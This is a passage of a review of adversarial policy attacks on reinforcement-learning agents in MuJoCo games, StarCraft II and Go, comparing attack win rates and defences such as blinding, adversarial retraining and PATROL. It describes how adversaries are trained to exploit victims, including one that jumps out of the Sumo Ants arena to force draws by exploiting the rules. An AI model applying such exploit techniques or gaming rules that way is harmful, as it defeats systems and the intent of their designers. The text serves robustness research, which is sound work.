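Bui and colleagues compared both attacks with two versions of their own in the MuJoCo games. Their method trains an extra neural network, the imitator, to predict the victim's next action, and gives this prediction to the adversary as an additional input. In the enhanced version, the imitator also learns to play well against the adversary. Each figure below is the opponent's win rate over 1,000 games against the victim:

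| Game | Regular opponent | Own-reward attack | Value-difference attack | With imitator | With enhanced imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The value-difference attack beat the own-reward attack by 32, 12 and 14 points in the three humanoid games. Each win rate comes from 1,000 games, so chance in the matches accounts for only about 3 points either way. Bui and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between training runs.

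In Sumo Ants, by contrast, the value-difference attack won only 2% of games, compared with 10% for the own-reward attack and 39% for a regular opponent. Its non-loss rate was the highest of the three, at 81%, compared with 41% for the own-reward attack and 56% for the regular opponent. The value-difference attack is therefore stronger in this game only for an attacker who is content to keep the victim from winning.

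It is unclear how independent this evidence is, because Bui and colleagues don't say whether they trained the two older attacks again. They report using the same experimental settings as the earlier papers, including "pre-trained parameters". If they retrained the attacks, their results replicate the advantage in the humanoid games. If they used released adversaries, their results confirm those agents' win rates but don't show whether the training method would produce equally strong adversaries again.

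The method of Bui and colleagues comes closest to the missing test of plain PPO, because it trains the adversary with a standard algorithm on the difference in rewards. The version with the ordinary imitator did better than the value-difference attack in Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans, worse in You Shall Not Pass and equally badly in Sumo Ants. A standard algorithm can evidently train strong adversaries on this objective. Bui and colleagues did not test the difference in rewards without the imitator's predictions, so it is unclear how much of the adversaries' strength came from those predictions.

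Later attacks also change the adversary's reward. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) use large language models and repeated revision of the reward to train agents that lead the victim into poor actions. In *Improving Adversarial Training for Two-player Competitive Games via Episodic Reward Engineering*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) record how earlier games turned out and adjust the reward to favour states that tend to lead to wins. They report that their attack outperforms existing methods in MuJoCo games.

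## What the attack exploits and whether retraining removes it

The victim may lose because the adversary confuses its network with odd body positions, plays the game well, or uses a gap in the rules. A high win rate does not show which. Guo and colleagues looked for the cause by hiding the adversary from the victim, and found that it differed between games. They then retrained the victims against the adversary, which made the victims much harder to beat in four of the five games. But they never trained a new adversary against the retrained victims. When other researchers did this with similar defences, the new adversaries often won.

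### Blinding the victim

Guo and colleagues repeated the blinding test of Gleave and colleagues in all five games, setting the part of the victim's input that describes the adversary to zero. Blinding should rescue a victim that loses because of what it sees, but help little against an adversary that simply plays well. These are the victim's non-loss rates against adversaries trained on the original, sighted victim:

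| Game | Value-difference attack, sighted | Value-difference attack, blinded | Own-reward attack, sighted | Own-reward attack, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 14% | 94% | 45% | 97% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26% | 98% | 48% | 97% |
| Sumo Humans | 53% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| Sumo Ants | 86% | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| StarCraft II | 2% | 24% | 64% | 98% |

In Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, both attacks clearly work through the victim's input, as Gleave and colleagues had found. In Sumo Humans, blinding the victim mostly turned its losses into draws. Its wins rose only from 22% to 25% against the value-difference adversary and fell from 34% to 12% against the own-reward adversary, perhaps because a victim has trouble pushing over an opponent it cannot see.

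In StarCraft II, the attack seems to work for a different reason. The blinded victim, which couldn't see the enemy army, still won 65% of games against the own-reward adversary but only 4% against the value-difference adversary, so blindness alone doesn't explain its losses. Guo and colleagues suggest that their adversary wins here because its policy is stronger, not because it confuses the victim. The transfer test supports this explanation, since the same kind of adversary also did very well against an agent it had never met.

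Guo and colleagues also recorded activations, the numbers that the units inside the victim's network output during play. They fitted a probability distribution to the activations from games against one opponent, then used it to calculate the likelihood of the activations from games against other opponents. The two attacks had similar effects on the victim's network in the three humanoid games. The effects were very different in StarCraft II, and Guo and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits a different and more threatening weakness. But a strong player would also put the victim in unfamiliar situations, so unusual activations do not show whether the network has a hidden flaw or the victim is simply the weaker player.

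The sighted victim's results vary between experiments. Its non-loss rate against the value-difference attack in Kick and Defend is 14% in the blinding experiment and 26% in the retraining experiment. In Sumo Ants, the rates are 86% and 97%. The changes of 70 or 80 points from blinding are far larger than these differences of 11 or 12 points, but the 14-point change in Sumo Humans is not.

### Draws in Sumo Ants

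Blinding the victim makes no difference in Sumo Ants because the adversary doesn't need to influence it. The adversary jumps out of the arena before the two robots touch, and the rules count this as a draw. The own-reward adversary stays still instead.

Only one attack learned to jump because a draw costs the adversary as much as a defeat, so avoiding defeat pays only on the difference. Let $w$ be the adversary's probability of winning and $l$ its probability of losing. Leaving aside discounting and intermediate rewards, its expected reward and the expected difference between the two players' rewards are

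$$\text{own reward}=2000w-1000,\qquad \text{difference}=2000(w-l).$$

The results that Bui and colleagues measured in this game give the following scores:

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Own reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-reward adversary | 10% | 59% | −800 | −980 |
| Value-difference adversary | 2% | 19% | −960 | −340 |
| Regular opponent | 39% | 44% | −220 | −100 |
| Hypothetical adversary that always draws | 0% | 0% | −1000 | 0 |

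Each adversary scores better than the other on the measure it was trained to maximise. The regular opponent scores better than both on both measures, so neither attack found the best available policy. An adversary that drew every game would score even better on the difference, and jumping out of the arena takes much less skill than winning at sumo.

Discounting may explain why the own-reward adversary stays still. A penalty counts for less the later it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 1,000 points after 500 steps counts as losing about 7, so an adversary that expects to lose or draw anyway gains by waiting.

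Guo and colleagues describe the jump as abuse of the game's unfairness and count the ability to find it as a strength of their method. The discovery is useful to the game's designer but reveals little about the victim, which can do nothing about an opponent that leaves before contact. The remedy is to change the rule, as Gleave and colleagues had done.

### Retraining on the adversary's games

Adversarial retraining continues the victim's training on games that include the adversary. Guo and colleagues split the games evenly between the adversary and a regular opponent, so that the victim would not forget how to play normally. They retrained one set of victims on the value-difference attack and another on the own-reward attack, then tested each set against both adversaries. The figures are the victims' non-loss rates:

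| Game | Original victim vs value-difference | Retrained on value-difference, vs value-difference | Retrained on value-difference, vs own-reward | Retrained on own-reward, vs value-difference | Retrained on own-reward, vs own-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 26% | 68% | 66% | 35% | 73% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 30% | 93% | 94% | 86% | 91% |
| Sumo Humans | 63% | 90% | 82% | 71% | 80% |
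| Sumo Ants | 97% | 98% | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| StarCraft II | 2% | 89% | 99% | 4% | 87% |

Victims retrained on the value-difference attack generally resisted both attacks. Retraining on the own-reward attack gave much less protection against the value-difference attack, and almost none in StarCraft II. Guo and colleagues therefore advise developers to retrain against the strongest attack they have. This matters less in You Shall Not Pass, where retraining on the weaker own-reward attack worked nearly as well.

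The results in the paper's text are slightly more favourable than those in its tables. The text gives 96% for You Shall Not Pass, where the table has 93%, and puts the other games above 70%, although the table has Kick and Defend at 68%. Neither discrepancy changes the overall result.

Guo and colleagues retrained victims with different shares of games against the adversary, from none to all in steps of 10%. In Sumo Ants, the victim's results hardly changed, as one would expect if the adversary is exploiting the rules. In Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, a 10% share was enough to help. In general, a larger share made victims better against the adversary and worse against regular opponents, and the best balance differed from game to game.

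Guo and colleagues report that retraining with the even split had a negligible effect on play against a regular agent. This is roughly true of the MuJoCo games, where the victims' win rates changed by at most 7 points over 100 games. In StarCraft II, however, the victim's win rate against the regular agent rose from 46% to 83%. A victim that had only learned to ignore a trick would not improve so much against a regular agent, so this is further evidence that the StarCraft II adversary plays well and that the victim learned from it.

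Bui and colleagues found clearer evidence that retraining can weaken a victim against a regular opponent in the sumo games. They also retrained victims on a mixture of the value-difference adversary and a regular opponent, then played 1,000 games against the regular opponent. The victim's non-loss rate fell from 93% to 84% in Sumo Humans and from 61% to 48% in Sumo Ants, while victims improved slightly in the other two games. Guo and colleagues had seen rises of 4 or 5 points in the sumo games, which could easily be chance in 100 games, but falls as large as Bui and colleagues found could not easily be chance over 1,000. The two teams may have used different regular opponents or had different luck in training, so retraining may not always weaken the victim.

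They also tested the retrained victims against an adversary from their own, stronger attack. In Kick and Defend, the original victim avoided defeat in 11% of games, a victim retrained on the own-reward attack in 34%, and one retrained on the value-difference attack in 53%. The figures in You Shall Not Pass were 33%, 46% and 58%. Retraining on the value-difference attack gives some protection against an adversary that the victim did not face in training. But this adversary was trained to beat the original victim and was not retrained against the new ones.

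### New adversaries against retrained victims

A real attacker could adapt by training a new adversary against the retrained victim. Gleave and colleagues had already tried this in You Shall Not Pass. Retraining the runner cut the original adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. They ran their attack again on the retrained runner, and the new adversary won at least as often as the old one had against the original runner. This was true whether the runner had been retrained against the adversary alone or against both the adversary and a regular opponent.

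The old adversary made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones won by lying on the ground and tripping it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining had removed the runner's confusion and forced the attacker to interfere physically. They hoped that training against a larger and more varied set of adversaries would give broader protection.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that hope on a much larger scale. It studied defences for KataGo, the Go program that Wang and colleagues had beaten. The known attack gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which the adversary then captures. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program, using 8% as much compute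 as the defence had used. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, with only a slight variation on the old strategy.

After nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, the final victim beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the victim's compute, won 81% of games when the victim used 512 search steps per move, and only 4% when the victim used 4,096. The last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% when the victim used 65,536 steps. It had used 26% of the victim's compute, so repeated retraining increased the compute needed for attacks but didn't stop them.

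Go is zero-sum, so these results don't show which reward an attacker should use. They do show that a retrained victim's wins against the adversary it trained on can be weak evidence of robustness. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding one, and the retrained victims in the 2021 paper faced only a fixed attack.

### PATROL and the search for an equilibrium

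Three of the four people who developed the value-difference attack later took the same view of retraining in *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023), writing that an attacker can easily bypass retraining by training a new adversary. They cite the 2021 paper as having demonstrated this, which overstates what it tested. It showed that retraining on one attack may not protect against another, but both adversaries had trained against the original victim rather than the retrained one.

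Their own argument uses the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The victim wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If the victim shows heads with probability $p$ and the adversary with probability $q$, the victim's expected reward is

$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Suppose the victim shows tails slightly more often than heads. The adversary's best reply is always heads. Retraining then teaches the victim to show heads every time, a new adversary switches to tails, the victim follows, and the cycle starts again. Each round of retraining defeats the latest adversary but lets the next one exploit the victim completely. If the victim showed heads and tails equally often ($p=\tfrac12$), the expected reward would be zero whatever the adversary did, but retraining against one adversary at a time never settles there. The team's policies also failed to settle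 over ten rounds of retraining in You Shall Not Pass, simulated Pong, and StarCraft II.

The even split is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. In a zero-sum game, playing an equilibrium policy also guarantees the victim at least its equilibrium result against any adversary. The opponent's equilibrium policy is already its best reply, and the opponent can only make the victim do worse by doing better itself.

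PATROL searches for such a policy during training. It keeps several candidate policies for each player, two in the main experiments, and uses PPO to train each candidate against the strongest of the other player's candidates. Training took about 1.8 times as long as ordinary self-play. The team then trained new adversaries against the finished policies, using the own-reward attack and the earlier attack of Wu and colleagues. In most of the six games, these adversaries won less often than adversaries trained against self-play victims, though the difference was hard to see in Sumo Ants. This is better evidence of robustness than the 2021 retraining results, because the adversaries could adapt to the defended victim.

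The theoretical guarantee is less secure. The proof assumes that the candidates include the strongest possible opponent for each policy, which two candidates per player can't ensure. It also applies an inequality derived for a single small update to the whole distance between the current policy and the equilibrium. That step would be valid if the value function were concave (curving downwards everywhere), but *PATROL* claims the result for games where it isn't.

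Even a sound proof would show only that the victim's reward has some minimum, which could be low. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, one side won 76% of the time when two PATROL policies played each other. The guarantee also covers only zero-sum games in which both players move at once, which excludes Go and the general-sum games that the value-difference attack was designed for. In a general-sum game, an adversary may accept harm to itself in order to hurt the victim more, so an equilibrium doesn't guarantee the victim a minimum reward. A developer could make the game zero-sum by training both players on the difference between their rewards, but the minimum would then apply to that difference and not to the victim's own reward.

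The team tested PATROL against the value-difference attack in one general-sum game, a version of You Shall Not Pass with intermediate rewards. When the attack targeted one side, it won 71% of games against the PATROL policy and 77% against the self-play policy. When it targeted the other side, it won 23% and 29%, respectively. PATROL lowered the attack's win rate by about 6 percentage points in each case, a modest gain. The team reported no comparable test in StarCraft II, where the value-difference attack had been most successful.

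Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested both defences in small StarCraft II battles. Their adversaries control neutral units and disrupt the victim without fighting it. With one victim and one adversary, a victim trained with PATROL won 82% of games under attack and 98% without it. When Peng and colleagues changed the number of adversaries and retrained them, the victim's win rate under attack fell to 38%. This doesn't contradict PATROL's guarantee, which covers only two players, but attackers aren't restricted to two-player games. Simple retraining did worse in a harder battle. It raised the victim's win rate against the known adversaries from 0% to 80% but lowered its win rate with no adversary present from 95% to 35%.
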